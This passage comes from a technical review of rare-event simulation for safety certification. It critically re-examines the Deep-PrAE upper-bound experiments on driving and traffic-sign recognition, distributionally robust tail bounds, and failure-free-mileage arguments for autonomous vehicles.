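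The hull bound may have used fewer safe runs. The paper mentions discarding some of them at random to save computation. The learned set may also have left out part of the region outside the hull, in which case the Deep-PrAE bound would have lost its guarantee, even though it was above μ in this test.

At γ = 2, the reported relative error was over 500% for the hull bound and about 40% for the Deep-PrAE bound. These percentages are hard to interpret because a relative error calculated from the draws in the usual way cannot exceed 100%, so the 500% must be on another scale, perhaps relative to μ. The paper defines relative error as the variance ratio of a single draw, but on that scale a figure below 5% would require more than 95% of the cross-entropy draws to be failures.

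If the 40% is an ordinary relative error, it is large for an upper bound. For example, if the outer probability were 1.3 times μ, more than a quarter of such estimates would fall below μ. Taking 100 times as many classifier draws would reduce the error to 4%.

Monotonicity accounts for nearly all of the gain over naive testing. Without it, 10,000 runs with no failure give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 10²⁰ times μ.

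A probability as small as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ is useful for testing the mathematics but means little as a statement about risk. If the true standard deviation of a normal input were 10% larger than assumed, an event ten assumed standard deviations from the mean would be about 6,400 times as likely. The concerns Lam lists about this work include errors in the modelled tails and how to interpret such small probabilities.

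### Outside a five-dimensional ball

In the next test, the inputs are five independent normals with mean 0 and variance 0.5, and the system fails when the point they form is at least γ from the origin. Moving any input further from zero increases this distance, so the failure set is monotone for every combination of signs. As with the earlier circle, there are infinitely many dominating points, and no finite mixture can cover them all.

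The squared distance follows a scaled chi-square distribution, which gives an exact answer. As γ rises from 4 to 6, μ falls from 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁴. At γ = 4.75, μ is 1.37 × 10⁻⁸, but Arief and colleagues state 1.18 × 10⁻⁸, which is 14% lower. The under-estimates in this test are therefore slightly worse than reported, and an upper bound between the two values would look valid against the stated value when it was too low.

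Cross-entropy with 25, 50 or 75 Gaussian components underestimated μ throughout this range. Adding components reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. Once the number of samples exceeded 20,000, the reported errors were small enough to make the estimate look reliable.

Deep-PrAE gave upper bounds above the stated μ with networks of 10, 15 and 20 hidden units. Larger networks gave tighter bounds and had more dominating points:

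| Hidden units | Dominating points | Distance of the faces, as a share of the radius | Smallest possible c in this geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 83% | about 44 |
| 15 | 80 | 87% | about 16 |
| 20 | 153 | 91% | about 6 |

The last two columns are a rough calculation for γ = 4.75, not a result of the experiment. The calculation assumes the network's safe region is a polytope inside the ball, with one flat face for each dominating point. The polytope's corners cannot lie outside the ball, so its faces must lie some distance inside the surface. The figures are for an ideal arrangement in which the faces divide all directions equally. A trained network's faces would probably be less well placed, which would give a looser bound.

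With 49 dominating points, Deep-PrAE had a much lower relative error than cross-entropy with 50 components. Arief and colleagues take this as evidence that their method is superior, but the reported relative error does not include the looseness of the outer set, which is at least a factor of 44 in the ideal case above.

They also describe the ball as extremely hard for existing importance sampling methods. It is hard for mixtures of shifted Gaussians, but a much simpler proposal distribution works well. If the tester keeps the mean at zero and triples the standard deviation of every input, the variance ratio is about 17, and 1,700 runs are enough to estimate μ itself with a relative error of 10%. The factor does not have to be exactly three, since doubling the standard deviation takes about 5,700 runs and quadrupling it takes about 2,300. Deo and Murthy's method, which stretches inputs outwards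 from the origin, uses a similar idea, but none of the three tests compares against it.

### A ten-step random walk

The last of the three problems is standard in rare-event simulation. A walk starts at zero and takes ten independent, normally distributed steps. The system fails if the running total ever exceeds 11. Making any step larger raises the running total from that step on, so the failure set is again monotone.

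Here Arief and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget between the two stages. They gave each version of Deep-PrAE 30,000 samples and varied how many were labelled runs. All versions gave valid upper bounds, at most 2.5 times μ, with relative errors below 5%. Naive Monte Carlo still had a relative error of 15% after a million runs.

The version with 17,500 labelled runs and 12,500 second-stage draws gave a tighter and more precise bound than versions with fewer labelled runs. The extra labels reduced the bias, and 12,500 draws were still enough to keep the sampling error small. According to the paper, results will probably get worse if the first stage takes much more of the budget.

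This trade-off arises mainly because the experiment counts simulator runs and classifier draws equally. With a slow simulator, a tester would use the whole simulation budget for labelled runs, then make as many classifier draws as needed.

Failures are much less rare in this test than in the other two. A relative error of 15% after a million naive runs implies that μ is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 44 failures in a million runs. From 44 failures, the exact binomial method would give a 95% upper limit of about 1.3 times μ. That is tighter than a bound of 2.5 times μ, but it requires 57 times as many simulator runs as the 17,500 labelled ones.

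With the same number of simulator runs, Deep-PrAE has only a small advantage over the naive method. A naive series of 17,500 runs has a 46% chance of containing no failures, in which case the rule of three gives a limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, or 3.9 times μ. One failure would raise the limit to 6.1 times μ. The naive limit requires no assumption about the failure set, so a tester who doubts monotonicity loses little by using it at this level of rarity. If μ were a thousand times smaller, the same failure-free series would give a limit 3,900 times μ.

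### What a known answer can test

These experiments check whether the whole procedure works when its main assumption holds. A mistake in training, threshold setting, the search for dominating points or the final sampling could push the bound below μ. The reported bounds stayed above the reference values, which is useful evidence that the software works as intended.

The experiments are much less informative about what happens when monotonicity fails. The ball and the walk satisfy it exactly, and so does the two-input set if the coefficients in its score are positive. A bound below μ would therefore have indicated a calculation error or bad luck in the sampling. Testing the assumption would require adding a failure region that violates it, such as a small pocket of failures close to the mean, and measuring how far the bound falls below the true failure probability.

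Arief and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of their work that Deep-PrAE has no guarantee for sets that are not monotone. They suggest that a tester could train a mapping to new coordinates in which the set becomes monotone, but they do not test this. The tester would also have to show that the mapped set is monotone, which is as hard to establish from a limited number of runs as the original assumption.

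A handful of successful tests is also weak evidence of how often a bound fails. If a bound holds in all of 20 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 14%. Showing that a 95% confidence limit holds at least 95% of the time takes at least 59 independent trials if the limit holds in every one, and more if it does not. Results at neighbouring values of γ, or at increasing sample sizes within one series, are not independent trials if they share the same labelled runs.

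The researchers who developed Deep-PrAE also chose the failure sets, the competing methods and the settings. They acknowledge that the single-Gaussian version of cross-entropy was a deliberately simple baseline, and the version with two Gaussians did well on the same problem.

### Tests by other groups

No other group appears to have published a replication of these three experiments, although the code is public. The closest independent evidence comes from structural engineering, where researchers have tested related bounds on smaller problems.

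In his 2010 paper on monotone models, Bousquet used a family of artificial examples and a more realistic hydraulic model. He warns that a fixed sequence of test points can leave the upper bound very loose. His own starting procedure shows how this happens. Suppose two inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the system fails when both are at most 10⁻⁴, so the failure probability μ is 10⁻⁸. The procedure tests (½, ½), then (¼, ¼), and keeps halving both inputs until the system fails at the 14th point. Monotonicity then implies that μ lies between 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

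The lower bound is within a factor of three of the truth, but the upper bound is 24,000 times too high. Nearly all of the excess comes from inputs where one coordinate is tiny and the other is not, because the diagonal does not pass through them. The position of the labelled runs can matter far more than their number. Two more safe runs, at (0, 0.00011) and (0.00011, 0), would reduce the upper bound to 1.21 × 10⁻⁸.

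After this start, Bousquet switches to random test points in the undecided region, which also allow him to estimate μ directly. In numerical tests, he examined the bias of that estimate when there are few runs. He reduced the bias by training a neural network to approximate the failure boundary and repeating the procedure on that approximation, where the answer is known.

Other tests use a statistical model of the simulator instead of assuming monotonicity. *Estimating a probability of failure with the convex order in computer experiments* (2019) fits a Gaussian process to 30 simulator runs and calculates 95% credible bounds, which contain the failure probability with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. Two strategies that chose each new run based on earlier results performed well. But the true failure probability was 4.6%, so 30 naive runs would usually include a failure too.

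Bousquet's 2024 review describes a related method that uses a Gaussian process to find a region that is safe with high probability. The method recovered such regions very well in problems with few inputs, but took about 200 simulator runs on a real industrial problem with two inputs. Deep-PrAE's two-input test used far more, 10,000 labelled runs. However, the problems differ, and the Gaussian process method relies on the simulator's output varying as its statistical model assumes.

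## Simulated driving and traffic-sign recognition

Arief and colleagues also tested Deep-PrAE on a driving simulation whose crash probability nobody can calculate. An automated car follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The automated car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula in traffic research that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. The human driver changes the throttle every four seconds, which gives 15 random inputs. Each new throttle position is normally distributed around the previous one, and the system fails if the gap between the cars falls below zero.

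The parameter γ sets how hard the automated car can accelerate and brake. The limit is 2 metres per second squared at γ = 1 and 4 at γ = 2, so crashes become rarer as γ rises. In one crash shown in the paper, the lead car braked repeatedly until it was slowing down faster than the follower could, and the cars collided after 23 seconds.

### Car following with 15 inputs

At γ = 1, the set outside the safe hull had 5,644 dominating points, while the network's outer set had 42. Finding the hull's points took four times as long, and the resulting bound had three times the relative error. The budget was 10,000 samples, including the labelled runs, so the hull's mixture had fewer than two draws per component.

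Arief and colleagues report that the network also gave tighter bounds, "10⁻² vs 10⁻⁶ in general". These figures are probably ratios of each lower bound to its upper bound. They can't be the upper bounds themselves, because the network's bound would then be the looser one. If they are ratios, the network's upper bound was about 100 times its lower bound and the hull's was about a million times its lower bound, so the network's conservativeness ratio c was at most about 100.

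Naive Monte Carlo produced no crash at any γ. With 10,000 runs, that gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the crash probability. Any lower bound depends on monotonicity. The true μ is unknown, so the experiment cannot show whether the Deep-PrAE bounds were valid.

Arief and colleagues conclude that multilevel splitting and cross-entropy with a single Gaussian both gave estimates that were too low, although those estimates looked stable. Two other methods, cross-entropy with 64 Gaussians and the variant of Deep-PrAE that counts only true failures, gave higher estimates. These are reasonable evidence for the conclusion if the gap is large, since an unbiased, nonnegative estimate is rarely many times its mean. They provide little information about how much higher μ might be.

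The evidence for monotonicity is a set of plots that vary two of the first five inputs at a time and hold the others constant. The crash region looks monotone in all of them. But five inputs form only 10 of the 105 possible pairs, and the plots would not show a violation that appears only at other values of the remaining inputs. Arief and colleagues list this simulation among tasks "close to being" orthogonally monotone. Even a small violation can matter, since an undetected failure region with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would make a bound of 10⁻⁸ false.

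### The claim of 400 seconds against 3.7 months

Arief and colleagues report that Deep-PrAE takes 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability at γ = 1 is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for naive Monte Carlo. They report a relative error of around 1% for the 1,000-run bound.

The paper's scale is the variance divided by the squared mean. On that scale, 1% means a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, which 1,000 draws would give if the ratio for a single draw were 10, a plausible value for a mixture of 42 Gaussians. If 1% were instead the standard deviation as a share of the mean, the single-draw ratio would have to be 0.1, far below the 6.4 of the simple one-input problem with a threshold of 5.6.

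The 400 seconds correspond to 0.4 seconds a run. If naive runs take equally long, about 24 million of them fit into 3.7 months. With μ at 10⁻⁸, there is a 78% chance that none of them crashes, in which case the 95% upper limit would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million crash-free runs, or 3.8 years, so the comparison seems to understate how long the naive method takes.

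It also leaves out some of the time Deep-PrAE needs. The experiment's 10,000 samples would take 67 minutes at the same pace, and training the network and searching for dominating points would add to that. The total is still a small fraction of 3.8 years. However, the naive Monte Carlo limit would hold without assuming monotonicity, and the Deep-PrAE bound may be very loose despite its small sampling error. If c is 100, the bound falls below 10⁻⁸ only when μ is below 10⁻¹⁰.

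### A cut-in with a car close behind

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* uses a scenario in which crashes are common enough for naive Monte Carlo to find some. An automated car is cruising in the right-hand lane with a second car close behind it when a third car cuts in ahead. The system fails if the automated car collides with either of them within nine seconds. Braking hard reduces the risk of hitting the car in front but increases the risk of being hit from behind.

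The 120 inputs are the relative positions and speeds of both cars, along and across the road, at 15 time steps (4 × 2 × 15). The paper calls the problem low-dimensional, although Arief and colleagues had described the 15-input car-following problem as moderately high-dimensional.

The test includes naive Monte Carlo; Deep IS, which counts only true failures; Deep-PrAE's upper bound, under the name "Robust Deep IS"; and the iterative version of that bound. The iterative version lowers the classifier's threshold only after its last batch of labelled runs, so its guarantee depends on the same conditions as the original bound's.

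Naive Monte Carlo and Deep IS both gave a crash probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The upper bound was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the iterative bound 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. The naive estimate, used as the reference, came from a million runs, which would contain about 20 crashes at this probability. That count gives an exact 95% confidence interval for μ of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. Both bounds lie above this interval, so they were very probably valid in this test.

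The same interval makes the published values of c uncertain. The data are compatible with values from 3.6 to 9.0 for the upper bound, published as 5.33, and from 2.2 to 5.5 for the iterative bound, published as 2.49. The value of 2.49 is also inconsistent with the paper's other figures, since 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 2 × 10⁻⁵ is about 3.3.

It is doubtful that the crash set is monotone. If the front car comes close at an early step, the automated car brakes sooner, which may leave it enough room to avoid a later crash. The bounds were high in this one test, but that does not prove that the outer set contained every crash.

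### Noisy traffic signs

The third application is a perception system called MicronNet, a compact neural network that correctly reads 98.7% of the images in a public collection of German traffic signs. Arief, Cen and colleagues took one correctly read image of each type of sign and added independent Gaussian noise to its pixels. A failure is a misread sign. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, so there are 1,024 inputs.

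With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the reported misreading probability was about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. Deep IS estimated 2.04 × 10⁻⁶, and the upper bound was 2.88 × 10⁻⁵. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the reported probability was 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ and the upper bound was ten times that. The Deep IS estimate was 0.91 times the reference value, which is within the sampling error.

These probabilities measure how often added noise makes MicronNet misread images it otherwise reads correctly, so they are not error rates for signs on a road. Without added noise, MicronNet misreads 1.3% of the collection, a rate 6,500 times as high as 2.0 × 10⁻⁶.

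*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* reports the number of samples each method needed, with a target relative error of 20% for the driving test and 10% for the signs with the weaker noise:

| Method | Driving: samples | c | Speed-up | Signs: samples | c | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 431,210 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 18,181,798 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deep IS | 178,832 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 418,983 | 1.02 | 43.4 |
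| Upper bound | 32,044 | 5.33 | 13.46 | 118,370 | 14.26 | 153.6 |
| Iterative upper bound | 40,231 | 2.49 | 10.72 | 199,372 | 9.54 | 91.2 |

Each method's relative error is a percentage of its own mean, so a larger estimate is allowed a larger absolute error. For the traffic signs, 10% of the upper bound is 143% of μ. The paper acknowledges that the allowed error grows with the estimate but does not adjust the speed-ups, which make the upper bound appear to be the fastest method in both tests.

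### The same precision for every method

The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of draws, so the tester has to multiply an upper bound's sample size by c² to bring its standard deviation down to the same fraction of μ as the other methods. The driving bound therefore needs 32,044 × 5.33², or about 910,000 samples, more than twice the published figure for naive Monte Carlo. The sign bound needs about 24 million, compared with 18 million for naive Monte Carlo.

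| Method | Driving: samples for an error of 20% of μ | Signs: samples for an error of 10% of μ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo, as published | 431,000 | 18.2 million |
| Naive Monte Carlo, calculated from μ | 1.25 million | 50 million |
| Deep IS | 182,000 | 436,000 |
| Upper bound | 910,000 | 24.1 million |
| Iterative upper bound | 249,000 | 18.1 million |

With the stronger noise on the signs, the adjustment is even more unfavourable to the bound. It raises the bound's sample count from 21,203 to 2.1 million, while naive Monte Carlo needed 90,239 samples.

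The adjustment accounts for sampling error but not the bias. For the iterative driving bound, it is also sensitive to c, whose value is doubtful. Using 3.3 instead of 2.49 raises the adjusted sample size from 249,000 to about 450,000.

### Where the naive figures came from

The published figures for naive Monte Carlo are inconsistent with the probabilities they are supposed to estimate. Reaching a relative error of 20% requires about 25 crashes. If the crash probability μ is 2 × 10⁻⁵, that would take about 1.25 million runs on average, and 431,210 runs would produce only about nine crashes.

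Estimating the sign-misreading rate to within 10% relative error takes about 100 misreadings, or 50 million runs if the rate is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. The published 18,181,798 runs would produce about 36 misreadings and a relative error of 17%. Arief, Cen and colleagues say they computed the target from more than 18 million naive samples, and that the first 100,000 contained one misreading. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* instead describes the single misreading as coming from "the whole 100,000 samples".

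The figure of 18,181,798 may come from a formula rather than a count of runs. Both papers give the number of naive runs as (1 − μ)/(μδε²), which becomes 20(1 − μ)/μ if δ is 5% and the error ε is left out. When μ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, this equals 18,181,798 to the nearest whole number. If so, the calculation used a probability about half the stated target.

The number of naive Monte Carlo runs affects the comparison with the true value as well as the speed-up. With 36 misreadings in 18 million runs, the 95% interval for μ is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, well below the bound of 2.88 × 10⁻⁵. With one misreading in 100,000 runs, the interval extends up to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, so naive Monte Carlo would not have confirmed the bound. The stated target would then presumably have come from Deep IS, which can underestimate μ without warning.

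Using the figures calculated from μ, the upper bound needs fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo, by a factor of 1.4 for driving and 2.1 for signs. For Deep IS, the factors are about 7 and 115. But if the other sign figures also follow the rule with the factor 20, they are five times too small. The upper bound would then need 120 million samples, more than twice as many as naive Monte Carlo, and the advantage of Deep IS over naive Monte Carlo would fall to a factor of about 23. The only clear result from these data is that Deep IS needs fewer samples than the upper bound.

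The largest published speed-up, 659, is for signs with a noise standard deviation of 0.125. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* explains that naive Monte Carlo was too slow here, so the naive sample size comes from the formula. The formula requires a value for μ, which probably came from Deep IS. If that estimate were ten times too low, the naive sample size, and therefore the speed-up, would be ten times too high.

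The sample sizes also imply that the proposals are much less efficient than the efficient ones in the theory. In the driving test, a relative error of 20% after 178,832 draws implies a variance ratio of about 7,200. The corresponding ratio for the traffic-sign test is about 4,200. A single shifted Gaussian had a ratio of 4.5 in the one-input example with a threshold of 4, where failures are about as rare as in the driving test.

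### What one sample costs

Second-stage draws for the upper bounds need only the classifier, while naive Monte Carlo and Deep IS need to run the tested system, a difference the comparison so far has ignored. In the driving test, 910,000 classifier draws take seconds, whereas the same number of nine-second driving episodes would take 95 days on a simulator running in real time. The labelled runs and the search for dominating points therefore take up most of the time needed to compute the upper bound, and its adjusted sample size hardly affects the total.

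If the outer set is valid, the tester can also remove the bias by simulating only the draws from p that land in that set. Reaching a relative error of 20% in the driving test still takes 1.25 million draws, but only about 140 of them need a simulator run, compared with up to 178,832 runs for Deep IS.

The saving is much smaller for the signs because MicronNet is a compact network. The search for dominating points, needed to prepare the proposal, took 72 hours. If MicronNet can classify a thousand images a second, naive Monte Carlo could make the 50 million draws in 14 hours.

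### Whether the guarantee covers the sign classifier

The bound for traffic-sign recognition was about 14 times the stated target, but it is certified only if the failure set is orthogonally monotone and the list of dominating points is complete, and neither condition is likely to hold.

Suppose noise brightens a few pixels so that a 3 looks like an 8, and the classifier misreads a speed limit. If the noise instead brightens the whole image by the same amount, every pixel changes at least as much as before and in the same direction, so monotonicity implies another misreading. But the contrast that created the false 8 is gone, and the classifier may well read the sign correctly.

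The hull would also be useless here even if misreadings were monotone. Both brightening and darkening a pixel can be harmful, so the tester has to treat each combination of brighter and darker pixels separately, and 1,024 pixels have about 10³⁰⁸ combinations. Even if all 40,000 images in the classifier's training set were safe runs, they could rule out inputs in at most 40,000 combinations, so a valid outer set would have a probability of almost exactly 1. A bound as low as 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ is possible only if the tester assumes a single dangerous direction for each pixel or uses a learned region that leaves out inputs that haven't been proved safe.

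The training data also raise doubts about the learned classifier. It was trained on unperturbed images, labeled by whether MicronNet had read each one correctly, and it predicted these labels with 96.5% accuracy. If MicronNet misread the training images as rarely as it misreads the benchmark, predicting that it read every image correctly would have been 98.7% accurate. The classifier's lower accuracy is less odd if the training set contained extra misread images. Even then, learning which photographs are difficult may not teach the classifier which noise patterns make an easy photograph difficult.

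The search for dominating points stopped at 100, although both papers say there are many more. The missing points rule out a confidence limit based on capped weights and would normally make an estimate too low. The upper bound stayed high, probably because the learned region was so much larger than the real failure set that even an estimate covering only part of it exceeded μ.

Deep IS has no such margin, so its close agreement with the target is more surprising. In the earlier experiment with handwritten digits, Bai and colleagues also got good estimates from an incomplete list of points, because noise in hundreds of dimensions spreads the draws widely enough to reach many other failures. The same may be true of the traffic signs, but this is hard to confirm because the origin of the target is uncertain.

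### Larger driving studies without upper bounds

Studies of more realistic driving systems usually estimate the crash probability itself, rather than an upper bound on it, or only search for crashes. Arief, Cen and colleagues cite importance sampling work by O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) among methods that reduce the simulation needed by orders of magnitude but handle relatively few inputs. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2021), who used reinforcement learning to build a driving environment with more dangerous encounters. They note that this approach works for larger systems but has no efficiency guarantee. Neither approach depends on monotonicity, and both can underestimate the crash probability without warning, which an outer set is meant to prevent.

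A result obtained with a simple driving model may not carry over to commercial software. The Intelligent Driver Model controlled the car in the 15-input experiment. In the truck test by Warner and colleagues, it collided in 40.1% of naive runs, whereas the commercial planner never did. A tester could estimate the model's collision probability in minutes of simulation, but the planner's is so small that its size is unknown.

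Warner and colleagues' two search methods could supply failing runs for an outer set or a proposal, but the runs they find differ enormously in how likely they are. The average log density under p was −2,870 for the collisions found by reinforcement learning and −1,491 for those found by the diffusion model. If both sets of collisions took equally long to develop, their typical densities differ by a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹. The collisions found by reinforcement learning would contribute practically nothing to μ. Almost every run drawn from a proposal built around them would end in a crash, but the resulting estimate of μ would still be far too low.

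The diffusion model's nine collisions also show that a single failure probability can combine failures with different causes. In four of them, avoiding the crash would have required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, which the truck could not do. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. A better planner might prevent those five but not the other four, so μ would fall by less than the improvement in the planner suggests.

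*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the volume of the set of dangerous scenarios and does not use the environment distribution, which describes how often each scenario occurs. This removes the need to collect large amounts of traffic data and to sample rare scenarios, but the result is not a crash probability. For example, suppose one system fails when a standard normal input is between 4 and 5, and another fails when it is between 6 and 7. Their failure sets have the same volume, but the first system fails about 32,000 times as often.

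If the tester also knows the highest density that p reaches in the dangerous set, multiplying it by the set's volume gives an upper bound on μ. This overstates the probability because it treats all dangerous scenarios as if they were as likely as the most likely one. For failures between 4 and 8, the bound is 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 17 times μ. With many inputs, the density varies far more across the set and the bound becomes much looser.

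*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) takes the opposite approach and focuses largely on p. Its "driving intelligence test" estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic that is meant to match real traffic in both ordinary driver behaviour and the frequency of safety-critical events. Each simulated driver has a probability of making each type of human error. The method scales these probabilities until the simulated frequencies of different crash types agree better with crash records.

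This calibration assumes that the crash rate caused by an error is proportional to the error's probability. This is reasonable when one driver's mistake is enough to cause a crash. If a crash requires two drivers to make independent mistakes at the same time, doubling both probabilities quadruples the crash rate. The calibrated traffic could then have the right total number of crashes but the wrong mix of causes, and an automated car that prevents some of these crashes better than others would get the wrong estimate.

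## From a simulated probability to risk on the road

An upper bound computed in simulation applies to the simulated system under the assumed environment distribution p. On the road, inputs follow some true distribution p\*, and the real system fails on a set S\* that may differ from the simulator's failure set. Let A be the outer set. Every real failure lies either inside A or outside it, so

real failure probability ≤ P\*(A) + P\*(S\* outside A),

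where P\* means probability under p\*. The tester has computed the probability of A under p, and P\*(A) can be far larger if p is wrong about extreme inputs. The other term covers real failures that the simulator treats as safe, and no simulation can bound it.

### Fitting p to recorded data

Engineers usually fit p to recorded driving or sensor data. Rare failures come from extreme inputs, and these data contain few or no examples of them, so μ depends on the part of p that engineers know least about.

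Suppose the system fails when a normal input with a known mean is 5.6 standard deviations above it, so that μ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The engineer estimates the standard deviation from recorded inputs and happens to get it exactly right. The data still allow for a larger one:

| Recorded inputs | 95% upper limit on the standard deviation | Failure probability at that limit | Multiple of μ |
|---|---|---|---|
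| 100 | 13% larger | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 36 |
| 1,000 | 3.8% larger | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.2% larger | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 |

Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, measure this kind of error with the bootstrap. The tester resamples the recorded data many times, refits p each time and recomputes the crash probability. Reweighting the existing simulation results by the ratio of the new density to the old one avoids more simulator runs. The spread of the recomputed probabilities shows how much the estimate depends on which data were collected.

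The table and a bootstrap of a fitted normal distribution both assume that the errors are normally distributed. Suppose the sensor is in a faulty state 0.1% of the time, and its errors then have three times their usual spread. The failure probability becomes 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 2,900 times μ. A thousand records would contain, on average, one from the faulty state, and it would probably look unremarkable.

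### The worst case within a given distance of p

A tester who doubts the shape of p can ask for the highest failure probability under any distribution close to p. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under the alternative distribution of the logarithm of its density divided by p's. If the alternative may differ from p by a divergence of at most η, the highest possible failure probability is the largest q that satisfies

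q ln(q/μ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − μ)) ≤ η.

The left-hand side is the smallest divergence that any distribution with failure probability q can have from p. The distribution that achieves it multiplies the density of every failing input by q/μ and scales down the density of all other inputs by a common factor. For small q the condition is roughly q(ln(q/μ) − 1) ≤ η. With μ = 10⁻⁸, the worst cases are:

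| η | Worst-case failure probability | Multiple of μ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 38 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,600 |
| 10⁻² | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 96,000 |

A divergence of 0.01 is small by ordinary standards. A normal distribution with a standard deviation 10% larger than p's has about this divergence from p. In the example with a threshold of 5.6, that difference raises the failure probability by a factor of 17. The worst case is much higher because it adds probability only where the system fails, and it takes less than 0.1% of the total probability away from all other inputs to do so.

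A tester with only an upper bound ν can substitute ν for μ. If ν is 10⁻⁷, the worst case for η = 0.01 rises from 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻³. A tenfold looser bound raises the worst case by only a quarter, and tightening the outer set lowers it only slightly.

The calculation also works in reverse. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Hu and Hong showed in 2013 that limiting the failure probability for every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler set is equivalent to setting a stricter limit under p alone. Keeping the worst case at 10⁻⁸ with η = 0.01 would require μ to be below 10⁻⁴³⁴⁰⁰⁰, which no simulation could support.

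### Narrower sets of distributions

The answer depends heavily on how the tester measures closeness. The chi-square divergence averages the squared relative difference between the two densities, which penalises large local increases much more. Its worst case is

q = μ + √(ημ(1 − μ)),

or 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for μ = 10⁻⁸ and η = 0.01, about a hundredth of the Kullback-Leibler figure. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) gives a general approximation for such sets. If the divergence is the average of f(density ratio) under p, the worst case is about μ times the ratio u at which f(u) = η/μ. For chi-square, f grows like u², but for Kullback-Leibler it grows only like u ln u, so the same budget allows a much larger u. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) likewise finds that Kullback-Leibler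 sets inflate rare events far more than the family that includes chi-square.

A smaller worst case is useful only if the set still contains the true distribution. The faulty-sensor distribution has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only about 0.0009 from the normal model, but its chi-square divergence is infinite, so a chi-square set of any finite size excludes it.

*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) uses extreme value theory, which models how quickly tails shrink, to build sets of distributions intended to preserve that rate. It shows that a Kullback-Leibler set can contain distributions with an infinite mean. A divergence that grows like the square of the density ratio can roughly halve the exponent of a Pareto tail, so a probability that falls like x⁻⁴ may fall only like x⁻². Preserving the rate avoids this, but the tester then needs enough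 extreme records to estimate the rate and a reason to believe that it continues beyond them.

Physical limits can also justify a narrower set. If tyre friction limits how hard a car can brake, distributions with harder braking don't belong in the set.

The tester can count how many recorded inputs fall in the outer set without assuming a shape for p\*. If the tester fixed the set beforehand and none of n independent records falls in it, P\*(A) is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The roughly 174,000 closing lane changes in the Michigan study would give an upper limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Getting a smaller upper limit from the same records requires an assumption about the tail.

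### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator can miss a real failure because it omits the cause. *TeraSim* (2025), a traffic simulation system, estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulator gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. The estimate therefore excludes crashes that begin with a missed pedestrian or a misread light, and even an exact upper bound on the simulated crash rate would not cover them.

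If the simulator returns a distance, the tester can allow for some error. *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (2018), which combines data from different kinds of tests, scores a cut-in by the minimum distance between the two vehicles. Suppose track tests show that the real minimum distance is never more than half a metre smaller than the simulated one. The tester can then include every real crash by counting all simulated passes of half a metre or less as failures. Checking the half-metre limit doesn't require any crashes on the track, but the limit has to hold in the extreme encounters that matter, where track tests are hardest to carry out.

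### Failure-free miles

Operation on public roads uses the true p\* and the real system. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, calculated how many failure-free miles would show that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At 95% confidence the number of miles is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million,

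which is the 3/n rule solved for n. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calls the 400 years silly because the fleet size is arbitrary, and 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Waymo's mileage partly supports this objection. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just short of the 275 million, and its cars drive millions more each week. But Kalra and Paddock were asking about evidence before release, and Waymo accumulated these miles by operating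 a commercial service.

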